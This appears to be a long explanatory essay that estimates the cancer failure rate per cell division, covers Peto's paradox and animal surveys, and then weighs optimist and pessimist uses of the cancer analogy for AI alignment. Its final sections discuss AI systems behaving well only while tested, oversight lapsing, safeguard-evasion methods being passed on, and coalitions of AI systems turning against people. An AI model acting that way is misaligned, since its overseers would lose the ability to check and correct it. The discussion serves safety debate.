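The American Cancer Society estimates that at least 40 percent of new cancers in American adults are potentially avoidable, close to the British figure. Smoking accounts for 19 percent of cases, excess body weight for 8 percent and alcohol for 5 percent. If the avoidable share applied evenly, removing all the known avoidable causes would lower the lifetime risk from 39 to about 23 percent. If Wu and colleagues are right, copying errors alone would produce a lifetime risk of about 4 to 12 percent.

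Both results are rough. Someone who avoids one cancer may live long enough to get another, so the lifetime risk would fall by less than the number of avoidable cases suggests. Wu and colleagues' range also describes individual types of cancer and may not hold for all of them together. Still, the range of 4 to 23 percent gives an idea of how far the lifetime risk might fall without external causes.

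Whether to subtract those causes depends on the question. A smoker's lung cancer grows from the smoker's own cells, and the body's defences failed to stop it, so it belongs in an estimate of how often bodies fail under Americans' current living conditions. For the cancers it covers, 39 percent is a reasonable estimate of that. It is too high, by a factor of about 1.7 to 10, as an estimate of how often bodies would fail without tobacco, excess weight and other external causes. Adding the omitted skin cancers would change the estimate without external causes little, because ultraviolet light causes about 90 percent of them.

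## Is the failure rate per cell division fixed?

A short formula converts the rate per division into the lifetime risk. Suppose every cell division has the same small probability *p* of starting a cancer, and no division affects any other. A person then avoids cancer only if all *N* divisions in a lifetime go well, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The lifetime risk is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ

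where e is about 2.718 and *Np* is the average number of cancers per person. For humans, *N* is about 10¹⁶. If *p* is 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, then *Np* is 0.49 and *P* is 39 percent. This does not test the formula, since that value of *p* comes from the 39 percent in the first place. But it makes it possible to work out what a lower risk would take. For a lifetime risk of 1 percent, *p* would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸, or one cancer in a quintillion divisions, which is about fifty times lower.

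A low failure rate gives little protection when there are enough chances to fail. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) illustrates this by applying the same formula to cells instead of divisions. If each cell has a one in a million chance of becoming malignant, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1 percent risk of cancer, and an animal with three million cells has a 95 percent risk. Human risk also rises steeply with the number of divisions. At the same rate per division, a person with twice as many divisions would have a 62 percent risk, and a person with ten times as many would have a risk above 99 percent.

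Real divisions are neither identical nor independent, since most take place in short-lived cells and the danger depends on the mutations a lineage already has. *Can Peto’s paradox be used as the null hypothesis* (Ducasse, Ujvari and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar objection to any calculation that gives every cell the same chance of turning malignant. The value of *p* is an average over very different divisions, and it could change if a body had more cells or lived longer. Comparing animals of different sizes is one way to test whether it does.

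### Peto's paradox

The table below applies the human rate to a mouse and to an imaginary whale with a thousand times as many cell divisions as a person. BioNumbers quotes the mouse figure from Weinberg.

| | Divisions in a lifetime | Average number of cancers at the human rate | Rate that would give a 39% lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10¹¹ | 0.0000049 | one in 200 billion |
| Human | 10¹⁶ | 0.49 | one in 20 quadrillion |
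| Whale | 10¹⁹ | 490 | one in 20 quintillion |

At the human rate per cell division, only one mouse in 200,000 would ever get cancer. A whale would get 490 cancers on average, the first after about 0.2 percent of its lifetime's divisions, and would have a one in 10²¹³ chance of getting none. The prediction for whales is clearly wrong, even without tumour counts, because whales live long enough to breed.

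Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox, after the British epidemiologist Richard Peto, who drew attention to it in the 1970s. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) reports that he had been studying how tumours form in mice and had found that the probability of cancer depended on how long the animals were exposed to a carcinogen. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so he wondered why their risk of cancer was not far higher. *Paradox resolved* (Kempes, West and Pepper, 2020) quotes Peto's remark that the risk in old age is "not vastly different in species with very different life-spans".

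Peto returned to the subject in 2015. As Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, reports, he wrote that "Doll's dilemma" or "Cairns' conundrum" would have been a better name, because the epidemiologist Richard Doll and John Cairns had both emphasised the importance of the problem. He also gave a rule for how much cancer to expect if all animals' cells were equally well protected:

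*K* ≈ *Dt*⁶

where *K* is the intrinsic risk, *D* is the animal's maximum body size and *t* its maximum lifespan. Doubling the body size doubles the risk, since there are twice as many cells in which a cancer could begin. Doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by 64, because many cancers need five or six changes in one lineage and a longer life leaves more time for each of them.

By this rule, humans should have an intrinsic risk about 700 billion times that of mice (1,000 × 30⁶), but the numbers of divisions in the table differ by a factor of only 100,000. A formula with a single fixed *p* therefore understates the paradox, because it ignores how changes accumulate over a long life.

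Lynch also applies the rule to the elephant and its small relative the rock hyrax, which both have a cancer prevalence of about 4.5 percent. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax and lives about three times as long. To have the same prevalence, it must be more than a million times less susceptible than the rule would predict from the hyrax. (Lynch's article gives a figure ten times higher, which its own inputs do not support.) Nunney (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a model in *Resolving Peto's paradox*. He started with a mouse that had a 1 percent lifetime risk and increased its size and lifespan to those of a human or a blue whale. Without any change to the mouse's defences against cancer, the risk rose to 100 percent.

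### What surveys of animals have found

The best evidence on other species comes from zoos, which know how old their animals are and routinely examine those that die. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) uses records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem results for 11,840. It counts only cancers that the pathologist thought had contributed to the animal's death. Cancer mortality ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 percent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial.

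Body mass made almost no difference to cancer mortality. Each doubling of mass was associated with a relative fall of about 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. For mammals with the same life expectancy, the model put cancer mortality at 3.8 percent for a species weighing one kilogram and 2.9 percent for one weighing about a tonne. Mass explained less than 1 percent of the variation between species. Doubling adult life expectancy was associated with a rise of about 25 percent, also not significant, whereas Peto's rule would predict a 64-fold increase in intrinsic risk.

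Many of the zeros are probably due to small samples. Vincze and colleagues found at least one cancer in every species with more than 82 post-mortem records except the blackbuck, an antelope with 196 records, and the Patagonian mara, a rodent with 213. Zoo pathologists are also likely to miss leukaemias and early tumours, and the diet and care of zoo animals may affect their cancer rates.

The largest collection of post-mortems, in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), gives a slightly different result. It covers 16,049 animals from 292 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Malignant tumours were more common in heavier species, but this appeared only when the researchers controlled for gestation length, since species with longer gestation had less cancer. The median prevalence of malignancy was 3.2 percent, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's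 report *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*.

Some species are far from the median for reasons other than size. The 2023 preprint of *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* reports benign or malignant tumours in 63 percent of ferrets and 35 percent of opossums, but in fewer than 1.3 percent of common porpoises. Averages also differ between surveys. *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women*, a review, cites two figures for the mean prevalence of malignancy in mammals, 9.8 percent from this collection and 4 percent from another study.

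Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, used data on 263 of these species to argue that there is no paradox to explain. Earlier researchers had mostly compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species. Butler and colleagues modelled the number of malignancies directly, adjusting for the number of post-mortems and for shared ancestry between species. In birds and mammals, malignancy rose with body mass, with a slope of 0.126 when both are on logarithmic scales. A species ten times heavier than another would therefore have about 1.3 times as much malignancy, and one a thousand times heavier about 2.4 times as much (1.2 to 4.6, given the uncertainty in the slope).

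A rise of this size leaves most of the puzzle unexplained. Simons reads Butler and colleagues' results as an increase from about 2.5 to 7 percent over a 3,000-fold range of body mass. If the smallest animals in that range had a 2.5 percent risk and the rate per division were fixed, the largest would average about 75 cancers each. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply similarly in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's claim allowed for size to make some difference, but far less than the number of cells would suggest.

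Much of this dispute is about how to define Peto's paradox. Lynch thinks Butler and colleagues' data refute the strict version, that size and cancer are unrelated, but not the looser version, that large animals get less cancer than their size would predict. Only the looser version matters for whether *p* is fixed, and neither side disputes it. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals grew larger "without experiencing the anticipated cancer burden".

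Researchers have not settled whether larger species get slightly more cancer or slightly less. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025) reanalysed Vincze and colleagues' data and found a small decrease with size. When it repeated the analysis on 50 resampled versions of the data, the decrease was significant in 45 by one measure of cancer mortality and in 30 by another. The number of post-mortems per species strongly influenced the results. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with the thousandfold differences in body size.

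Within a species, size does affect cancer risk. Vincze and colleagues cite evidence that larger people and dogs are more likely to develop cancer than smaller ones. This makes sense if defences evolve over many generations, because a tall person has more cells than a short one but broadly the same inherited protection. Larger species have had time to evolve better protection along with their size.

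### How elephants and whales lower the rate

Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, the gene for the protective protein p53, while the human genome has one. *Comparative study of the evolution of human cancer gene duplications across fish* (Baines, Meitern and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that the extra copies may explain why few elephants die of cancer. Simons cites another study of the same pathway, in which TP53 activates a "zombie" version of the gene LIF that helps kill elephant cells with damaged DNA.

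Elephants still get tumours despite these defences. Compton and colleagues cite two surveys that found tumours in about 41 percent of Asian elephants but malignancy rates of 0.4 percent and 14.6 percent, so most of the tumours were benign. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants have less malignancy than expected for their size but are not exceptional.

Even the higher of the two malignancy figures implies a much lower cancer rate per cell division than in humans. A 4,800-kilogram elephant has about 70 times the mass of a person. If it had 70 times as many cell divisions and the human rate per division, it would get about 34 cancers in a lifetime. The elephant's 14.6 percent risk corresponds to an average of 0.16 cancers, so its rate per division would be about two hundred times lower. The comparison is rough because the elephant figure comes from post-mortems and the human one from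 diagnoses, but that difference is unlikely to explain a factor of two hundred.

Whales appear to have other defences. Simons cites work on DNA repair in the bowhead whale, the longest-lived mammal, and Lynch cites a study linking an extra copy of a gene called CDKN2C to changes in how the bowhead's cells divide. Baines and colleagues report signs of selection in whales and dolphins on CXCR2, a gene involved in DNA damage and the spread of tumours. They also mention 71 duplicated genes, some of which help control cell growth. Most of this evidence is indirect, so these genes may not be the reason whales get little cancer.

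No single gene explains the pattern across mammals. Kempes and colleagues note that Caulin, Graham and others compared mammalian genomes and found that larger species did not have more tumour-suppressor genes overall. Small animals can also have strong defences. Baines and colleagues write that duplicated genes in an immune pathway can trigger the death of many cells together in blind mole rats.

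The changes needed to lower *p* may be small. Kempes and colleagues cite the same group's calculation that a whale with a thousand times as many cells as a human could have the same cancer risk if its stem cells divided two to three times more slowly. Requiring two more tumour-suppressor mutations before a cell lineage became malignant would have the same effect.

In Calabrese and Shibata's equation, with six changes required for cancer, a stem-cell lineage in the colon has about a 2.2 percent chance of having acquired any particular change by the age of 80. The chance of all six is 0.022⁶, so a modest reduction in the chance of each change greatly reduces the risk. Dividing the mutation rate by 3.2 lowers the risk about a thousandfold, because 3.2⁶ is about 1,000. Requiring a seventh change multiplies the risk by another 0.022, making it about 46 times smaller, and requiring an eighth as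 well makes it about 2,000 times smaller than with six.

By the same arithmetic, lowering the human lifetime risk to 1 percent, a fiftyfold improvement, would take either roughly halving the present mutation rate or adding one more required change. This is only a model, and it leaves out the growth of mutant lineages before the last change, but it suggests that ordinary differences between species could produce very large differences in *p*.

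Kempes and colleagues doubt that large animals need special defences. Larger mammals have slower metabolisms, and the blood supply per gram of tissue falls with the fourth root of body mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier gets a tenth as much blood per gram. They use simulations of how cells evolve in a tissue to estimate how much a smaller blood supply slows the development of cancer. By their estimate, the time before a cancer appears rises as body mass to the power 0.22, and lifespan rises at almost the same rate, with an exponent of 0.21. They conclude that the lifetime risk should be the same for mammals of any size.

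This explanation accounts for lifespan better than for size. Kempes and colleagues' model gives a roughly constant number of new cancers per unit of body mass over a lifetime, so a whale should still get far more cancers than a mouse unless something else protects it. Kempes and colleagues also suggest that the restricted blood supply may have evolved partly because it suppresses cancer, which would make it another defence. If slow metabolism does lower the risk, it is one more reason why *p* differs between species.

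### Different rates in one human body

The rate also varies between the tissues of a single person. Noble, Kaltz and Hochberg (2015), in *Peto's paradox and human cancers*, applied the compounding formula to each tissue in Tomasetti and Vogelstein's table. Ten times as many stem-cell divisions went with only about 3.4 times the risk, whereas the risk would be ten times as high if every tissue had the same rate.

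Risk per stem-cell division ranged from less than 10⁻¹⁴ in the small intestine to about 10⁻¹¹ in bone and thyroid, a nearly 10,000-fold difference. The small intestine has about 500 times as many stem-cell divisions as the thyroid but less than a tenth of the lifetime risk. Peto suggested in the 1970s that tissues with high turnover, such as the lining of the small intestine, might have evolved especially strong protection.

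Noble and colleagues then left out basal cell skin cancer, which is linked to sunlight, and cancers in high-risk groups, such as lung cancer in smokers. They added three cancer types missing from the original table and fitted a curve in which risk first rises in proportion to the number of divisions and then levels off. The curve levelled off at a lifetime risk of about 0.5 percent for a type of cancer, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

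That plateau is uncertain. A straight line fitted the data about as well as the curve. The data did not include breast or prostate cancer, which affect about 13 percent of American women and men respectively, and the colon's 4.8 percent is well above the plateau. Cancers in tissues with few stem-cell divisions, such as bone cancer of the pelvis at 0.003 percent, are far below it. Some of the 10,000-fold spread in rates may also be error. Noble and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing the risk by an estimated number of divisions, so overestimating the divisions makes a tissue look better protected. But an error of several-fold in the stem-cell counts would not produce a spread that large.

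Comparing cancers at the same site in the body better supports the idea that protection differs between sites. Among 24 types of cancer, the number of stem-cell divisions explained 68 percent of the variation in risk, and adding the site raised this to 89 percent. At a given site, risk rose almost in proportion to the number of divisions, as it would if each site had its own roughly constant failure rate per division. This resembles the pattern in animals, where size increases risk within a species but makes little difference between species. The evidence is thinner, though, because the 24 types were spread over nine sites.

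Noble and colleagues offer two explanations for the levelling off. Tissues with more divisions may have evolved stronger protection, or people may die of something else before a cancer has time to appear. Deaths from other causes probably do lower the risk of cancers that appear late in life, but they don't easily explain why the small intestine has so much less cancer than the colon, since the same people have both organs.

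A tissue can be protected against cancer without copying its DNA more accurately. De and Vibishan (2026) simulated a tissue growing from one cell to different sizes in *A mechanistic interpretation of patterns in mutation risk across biological scales*. They varied how quickly stem cells turned into specialised cells and how readily each type divided, but kept the chance of a mutation per division constant within each simulation. Larger tissues accumulated more mutations under some of these arrangements but not others. The model tracks mutations rather than cancers, but it shows that a tissue's structure can weaken the link between the number of cells and the risk.

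### A limit or a compromise?

One explanation for these patterns is that natural selection reduces the rate per division until lowering the lifetime risk further would hardly increase the number of surviving offspring. This fits the low rates of large animals and the higher risk of large individuals within a species. It also fits the variety of defences, since elephants and whales became large separately and each lineage would have had to evolve its own.

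Butler and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the evolutionary history of each species. They found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly had less malignancy than others of the same size today. In their model, this history was associated with 56 percent less malignancy for the Asian elephant, compared with 12 percent less for a fruit bat over 30,000 times smaller. They think that selection for large bodies also selected for better control of cell growth. However, Compton and colleagues object that the measure treats a lineage that shrank quickly the same as one that grew quickly. They add that defences might lag behind a rapid increase in size, which would produce more cancer.

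Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, calls the paradox circular, because animals could only become large and long-lived if they were already robust against cancer. On this view, good defences may have come before large bodies, but the failure rate per division must still differ between lineages.

If selection does adjust the rate, it does so loosely. If it held every species close to the same tolerable risk, the kowari would not be at 57 percent while dozens of other species are near zero. Part of the reason may be that zoos protect animals from the predators, hunger and disease that would kill many of them in the wild. Kokko and Hochberg accept that deaths directly attributable to cancer are rare in studies of natural populations, but argue that biologists should still consider cancer when studying the evolution of body size. Selection can act only on cancers that occur during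 a natural lifespan, and zoo animals may live long enough to develop many that they would not have had time to develop in the wild.

Old age has a similar effect in humans. A mutation that prevented every cancer after 65 would save far more people than one that prevented every cancer before 50, but it would spread slowly, if at all, because its carriers would already have had their children by the time it helped them. It might still do some good by keeping grandparents alive to help their families. Noble and colleagues note that most of the cancers in their data occur late enough to be shielded from present-day selection, but that defences that evolved to protect younger people still work in old age.

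Stronger suppression also has drawbacks, because many genes that can drive cancer are needed for normal growth and maintenance. Baines and colleagues note that losing these genes would be harmful.

Even if every animal would eventually get cancer, the human cancer rate need not be a lower limit. Speight (2021), in a doctoral thesis at Oxford, calls cancer "the inevitable fate for all multicellular organisms should they live long enough". The formula gives the same result, since for any *p* above zero the risk approaches 100 percent as the number of divisions grows. An animal therefore could not live for ever without getting cancer, but this does not set a minimum risk for a life of 80 years.

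Large animals show that a much lower rate is possible. Some have a thousand times as many cells as humans but no more cancer, and Caulin and Maley (2011) infer from this that evolution can suppress cancer a thousand times more effectively than it does in human cells. A fiftyfold improvement would lower the human lifetime risk to 1 percent. It is unknown whether human bodies could achieve this without serious side effects, but nothing about cell division itself seems to rule it out.

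The human rate per division is therefore better understood as a compromise between the benefits of preventing cancer and the drawbacks of doing so. Those benefits affect selection mostly in the years when people have and raise children. The 39 percent is the result of the same defences in people who often live into their eighties, and many of whom smoke, so it is not the level that selection arrived at.

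## How do optimists and pessimists draw opposite lessons?

Neither figure supports a conclusion about AI without a further claim about how bodies resemble AI systems. The people who have made such claims mostly argue from the fact that bodies work, or that cancer exists, without using a measured rate. An argument that starts from ten quadrillion cell divisions, or from 39 percent, is therefore partly a reconstruction, and some of the people whose ideas it uses would reject its conclusion.

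### The argument from success

Written out in full, the optimistic argument runs:

1. Any dividing cell could start a lineage that outgrows its neighbours at the body's expense.
2. A human body nevertheless goes through about ten quadrillion cell divisions with fewer than one cancer on average.
3. The way the body organises its cells makes this possible, since an ordinary cell on its own would lose to a cancer cell.
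4. The same kind of organisation can work for any group of agents, including AI systems.
5. People can therefore get very large numbers of AI systems to work for a common goal.

The division count and the conclusion are reconstruction, but the claim about organisation comes from a forum writer, who presents it as a story. A colony of bacteria is running short of food, and some of its members propose a "super-cell" with no limit on its size or energy use and no mechanism for destroying itself. Sceptics object that specialised cells will always have something to trade. The theorists answer that a horde of super-cells would eat them. On that reasoning, super-cells should have taken over the world, but animals today consist of ordinary cells, and hundreds of trillions of ordinary cells flew to the moon. Cells that throw off their limits still appear as cancers, and they often kill their hosts.

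The writer argues against the belief that progress requires a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The story likens a superintelligence to a tumour, and the writer expects that people would fail to control one. He or she advises people to get better at cooperating instead. The writer is therefore optimistic about well-organised groups but pessimistic about aligning a superintelligence. An optimist about AI alignment can use the story's premise but not its conclusion.

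Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, instead compares people to an animal's genes and a superintelligent AI to its brain. Genes can't see, learn or react quickly, but they build brains that can, and those brains mostly serve the genes by keeping the animal alive and getting it to breed. Miller mentions cancer only briefly, citing the body's many defences against it as a sign that selection favours genes that copy themselves steadily through offspring over those that multiply in a short burst inside one body. One could fairly call those defences evolved alignment, but Miller treats the history of genes and brains as a reason for caution.

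Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and his company Softmax have made the most direct attempt to apply the lesson of cells to AI. In Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, he argues that the same principles govern the alignment of any group of intelligent learners, from ant colonies to the cells of a body. In what he calls organic alignment, peers find their roles in a larger whole and remain individuals. He contrasts this with the hierarchical alignment he sees at most AI companies, which relies on steering and control.

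Softmax's *scaling alignment* argues against control. Any system of control depends on rules or a person in charge and fails when either is wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. Control therefore works best while an AI is weak and people need it least. Liver and muscle cells, by contrast, do different work but share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing.

Softmax plans to reproduce this in stages. Simple agents would first learn to align with one another in small groups, in game-like simulations. Each successful group would then act as a single larger agent, and these larger agents would learn to align in groups too, until the agents were capable enough to align with people. *scaling alignment* describes this plan but reports no results.

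Shear has said that organic alignment can fail at any step and that every agent has to keep aligning itself indefinitely. He compares the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups, though he admits this is a stereotype. He adds that cells need an immune system as well as a general tendency to cooperate. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* similarly says that an organism's changing parts need "constant vigilance" to stay aligned with large-scale goals.

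One of Shear's critics suggests that a clearer version of his claim would be that organic alignment makes large failures rarer and small ones more common. Cancer is an awkward example of that tradeoff, because it starts as a small failure in one cell and can kill the whole body.

### The argument from failure

The pessimistic argument has the same form:

1. Natural selection has been improving the body's defences against cancer for hundreds of millions of years.
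2. About 39 percent of Americans still develop a cancer that the statistics count.
3. The cause is general, because a part that stops serving the whole can gain by doing so.
4. AI systems will compete with one another or contain parts with goals of their own, and their designers will have far less time than evolution had.
5. Some AI systems will therefore become misaligned, whatever defences people build.

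The use of the percentage is again a reconstruction. Miller makes the point about time, and the claim that the cause is general appears in at least two independent sources.

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* lists fourteen situations in which agents who follow their own incentives produce a result that is bad for everyone. Cancer is the ninth. The fourth is an island of rats that at first have plenty of food and time for art. As the population grows and food runs short, any sect of rats that gives up art to look for food loses fewer members, and after enough generations no rat makes art. In each of the harsher examples, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and those who refuse die out. In cancer, cells sacrifice cooperation and multiply until the body dies. Alexander adds that some cells in a tumour may defect against the rest of it,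 which slows its growth.

Alexander writes that only the immune system keeps the incentive to turn cancerous in check. That leaves out the body's other defences, such as programmed cell death. The omission matters because cooperation looks more fragile if it depends on a single defence.

The biologist Michael Levin and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion from an unusual theory of cancer. They describe each agent by its "cognitive light cone", the largest goal, in space and time, that it can actively pursue. A single cell regulates little more than its own chemistry and food supply. But cells can exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, which lets them pursue much larger goals as a group. For example, a salamander's cells can rebuild a lost leg and then stop growing.

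Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) argue in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* that cancer results when cells lose this connection through a mutation or persistent stress. A disconnected cell returns to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to feed on. In the preprint's phrase, such cells are no more selfish than healthy ones but "have smaller selves".

Lyons and colleagues conclude that cancer is "an inevitable failure mode of collective behavior". Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, use nearly the same words and contrast cancer with parasitic infection, which comes from outside. "Inevitable" here describes a type of system, not the fate of each member. Any body whose cells could live for themselves can get cancer, but most Americans never receive a diagnosis of the kind counted in the 39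 percent figure. A pessimist can therefore infer from "inevitable" that the rate is above zero, but not how high it is.

Lyons and colleagues use economics to apply the theory to AI. Suppose Alice's parties are worth $10 to her and cost Bob $20 worth of sleep. Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to her and cost him only $10, he will put up with the noise. Lyons and colleagues argue that perfectly rational people would always reach one of these results, so standard economics cannot account for externalities, the costs that one agent imposes on another without agreement. They instead define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone.

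A tumour meets this definition because it grows inside the body, the body cannot regulate its growth, and seeing it does not cure it. On this view, a misaligned AI is the same kind of problem, and the remedy is to make each side able to respond to the other's interests. Lyons and colleagues suggest that markets could help, since a rise in the price of bread makes other shoppers respond to one person's shortage as if it were their own. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its proposals for AI are theoretical, but the group does regard cancer as treatable even though it calls cancer inevitable.

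### Holding both views

Alexander later wrote a more hopeful story about the same conflict, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). In it, the Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. A rival goddess cannot break that command, so she shows single cells that they will multiply further if they join together, with one becoming an eye and another a neuron. The Goddess of Cancer responds by calling to the cells inside each animal, and many obey her and form tumours.

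The pattern repeats at larger scales. Animals form packs and people form tribes, and then selfishness and war divide them. Each new kind of cooperation succeeds because it also helps its members multiply. By the end, people have followed the command so far that it no longer governs them, and they are free to pursue other things.

Alexander's story is a fable, so it can't serve as evidence about how often cooperation wins. But it describes the same mechanism as his gloomier essay with a different outcome. Competition among the essay's rats removes everything except the ability to compete, while in the fable cooperation helps make competitors stronger. Biology has examples of both, and which one applies to AI depends on whether AI systems that work well with people are also used and copied more than those that don't.

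A commenter on *Meditations on Moloch* drew both depressing and encouraging lessons from cancer. The commenter found it depressing that billions of years of evolution have not produced an immune system that reliably stops cancer, but encouraging that animals are still here, which the commenter didn't put down to luck. Cancer may kill one body, but by then two or three others may carry many of the same genes and ideas. The commenter then grew pessimistic again, because they understood Alexander's remedy for ruinous competition to be a single power strong enough to control it. One enormous organism might resist cancer better than any animal does, but it would have no offspring to carry on if it failed.

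The commenter changes only the unit of survival between the second reaction and the third. Life spread across many separate bodies can go on indefinitely despite a fairly high rate of fatal failure, but even a low rate would eventually end life that depended on a single body. Another commenter drew the practical lesson that closed borders could stop a failure in one society from spreading to the rest.

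### A conditional pessimist

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to a middle position. He argues that some conflict is to be expected within any complex system and that people can limit the damage. His view could be paraphrased as "Some misalignment is inevitable, but it need not mean doom," though this makes him sound less worried than he is.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from competition between companies and between armies. If most firms tell their AI agents not to break the law, and a few tell theirs only not to get caught, the agents in the second group have more options. They will sometimes do better, and other firms will copy the successful design, even if nobody wants selfish AI. Hendrycks also thinks people will gradually stop checking the work of agents that have gone months without needing correction.

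His main biological example of conflict inside a body is gut bacteria. They help digest food in return for a place to live, but their reproduction doesn't depend on their host's comfort. When antibiotics kill off competing bacteria, the survivors can multiply out of control and cause diarrhoea. This is a more moderate example than cancer, because the partnership works most of the time and people usually recover when it fails.

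Hendrycks concludes that giving each AI the right goal would not be enough, because a group can produce results that none of its members intended. His proposals include closer inspection of how AI systems work internally, regulation, and what he calls an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AI systems and people that restrains any member trying to take control. The coalition resembles an immune system, but he acknowledges that it would fail if one AI were more powerful than all the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if its AI systems decided to act together against people.

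He describes these measures as "some cause for optimism". He also thinks AI systems will probably be selfish by default, and that altruistic ones are unlikely to be the fittest. So he is pessimistic about what will happen if nobody intervenes, but unlike the most pessimistic people, he thinks intervention could work.

### Replies to the optimists

All the cells in a body start with the same genes, which gives them a reason to cooperate that AI systems may lack. In Scientific American, Athena Aktipis recalls writing computer simulations of cooperation as a student. In such models, cheaters generally outcompeted cooperators unless something such as genetic relatedness or norms of reciprocity restrained them.

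A skin cell's restraint benefits its genes because they can reach the next generation only if the whole body succeeds. Copies of one AI model can be even more alike than two cells, but they would be in the same position only if the success of the whole group, including the people in it, decided which models got copied. Under the competition that Hendrycks describes, the model most useful to whoever deploys it wins, whether or not the whole group benefits.

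Shear could answer that unrelated people also form teams and nations, so agents can come to share goals without sharing genes. That is true, and it fits Aktipis's point about reciprocity. But human teams fail far more often than one time in ten quadrillion, so an optimist who uses human cooperation to show that organic alignment can work among unrelated agents can't also use the failure rate of cells to show how reliable it would be.

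Miller warns that alignment looks easier than it was, because today's animals all descend from lineages whose defences worked. The warning applies to only part of the optimistic argument. The cancer rate per division describes the cells of people alive now, and it would be the same however many other lineages had died out. But the lineages that died out undermine the idea that such a rate was easy to reach, or that a first attempt would come anywhere near it.

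Miller also objects that evolution's method depends on a huge number of failures. He describes a 1991 simulation in which artificial creatures inherited one network that controlled their actions and another that rated the results as good or bad. In the first generations the second network was mostly wrong, so the creatures learned to get better at harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators. Only the deaths of creatures with bad networks corrected the error. Evolution could continue despite quadrillions of such failures, but Miller thinks the development of powerful AI could not.

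One reader replied that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether or not an engineer would find it difficult, so the number of deaths is not evidence of how hard AI alignment is. The reply is sound, but it helps the optimists less than it seems to, because by the same reasoning evolution's eventual success is not much evidence that alignment is easy for engineers. Softmax argues that organic alignment is the kind evolution has found most often. Another critic similarly objects that evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that such designs don't work.

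Ordinary cells also have an advantage over cancers that people may not have over AI. Moreddu and Levin point out that selection improves the body's ability to suppress cancers over the generations, but does not similarly improve the cancers. A tumour's method of evading the immune system is normally lost when the body dies, and the next tumour starts again from an ordinary cell. An AI that found a way round its safeguards could pass the method on, or people might copy the system without noticing what it had learned.

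Finally, selection among bodies gives cells one target, the survival and reproduction of the organism, and people have nothing so clear to offer an AI. Levin's *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, which doesn't mention cancer, argues that human societies disagree too much about what makes a good life for anyone to align AI with "human values" in general. This objection is weaker against the narrower aim of getting an AI to do what its operators intend, although operators can also disagree or want harmful things.

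Levin also worries that even simple artificial systems show goals and abilities that their designers did not put there. If so, an AI's real motives might have little to do with what people train it to do or with what it writes. He acknowledges that this claim is highly controversial, and it is much more speculative than his point about disagreement.

### Replies to the pessimists

Most cancers come after people have had their children, when natural selection does little to prevent them. A pessimist who argues that hundreds of millions of years of selection against cancer still left a 39 percent failure rate is therefore counting many decades of life in which selection hardly acted. If AI developers care about failures late in a system's life, they can protect against them, which natural selection could not do.

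Companies are less certain to care about late failures. Hendrycks predicts that oversight will lapse after a long run of good behaviour, which would be a similar neglect of late failures, driven by commercial pressure instead of natural selection. The reply shows only that a high lifetime risk is avoidable in principle.

Engineers also have large advantages over evolution. They can test a defence before it is needed, start again with a different design instead of modifying an existing one, look inside a system while it runs, and restrict what it can reach. These advantages weaken any direct inference from how often bodies fail to how often AI systems will.

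But an AI may have foresight, as its engineers do. A cancer cell can evade the immune system, but it can't anticipate what a doctor will look for. Hendrycks compares a deceptive AI to the Volkswagen cars that kept their emissions low during regulators' tests but not on the road. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over. The advantage would then go to whichever side could predict the other better, a contest with no precedent in biology.

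Medicine successfully treats many of the cancers that the body's defences miss. Fewer than half of the people who develop a cancer counted in the statistics die of one. Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the electrical signals between cells reduced tumour growth, and others that prevented or reversed tumours. If cancer is partly a loss of communication between cells, doctors might one day treat some of it by restoring that communication instead of killing the cells. The forum writer gives medicine as another example of what large groups of ordinary cells can achieve together.

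The comparison is encouraging for AI systems that people can still understand and switch off. Doctors work from outside the tumour and have a large advantage in knowledge over it. People overseeing an AI more capable than they are aren't guaranteed either advantage, and other AI systems might have to do the doctor's work. Hendrycks's coalition would have roughly this role, with the risks he attaches to it.

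One commenter objected that Alexander's general argument proves too much. If agents that sacrifice the common good always outcompete those that don't, the first multicellular organisms should have fallen apart into single cells, and they did not. The objection refutes the claim that defectors always win, but not the weaker claim that they have an advantage that something must constantly counteract, which is also how biologists describe cancer.

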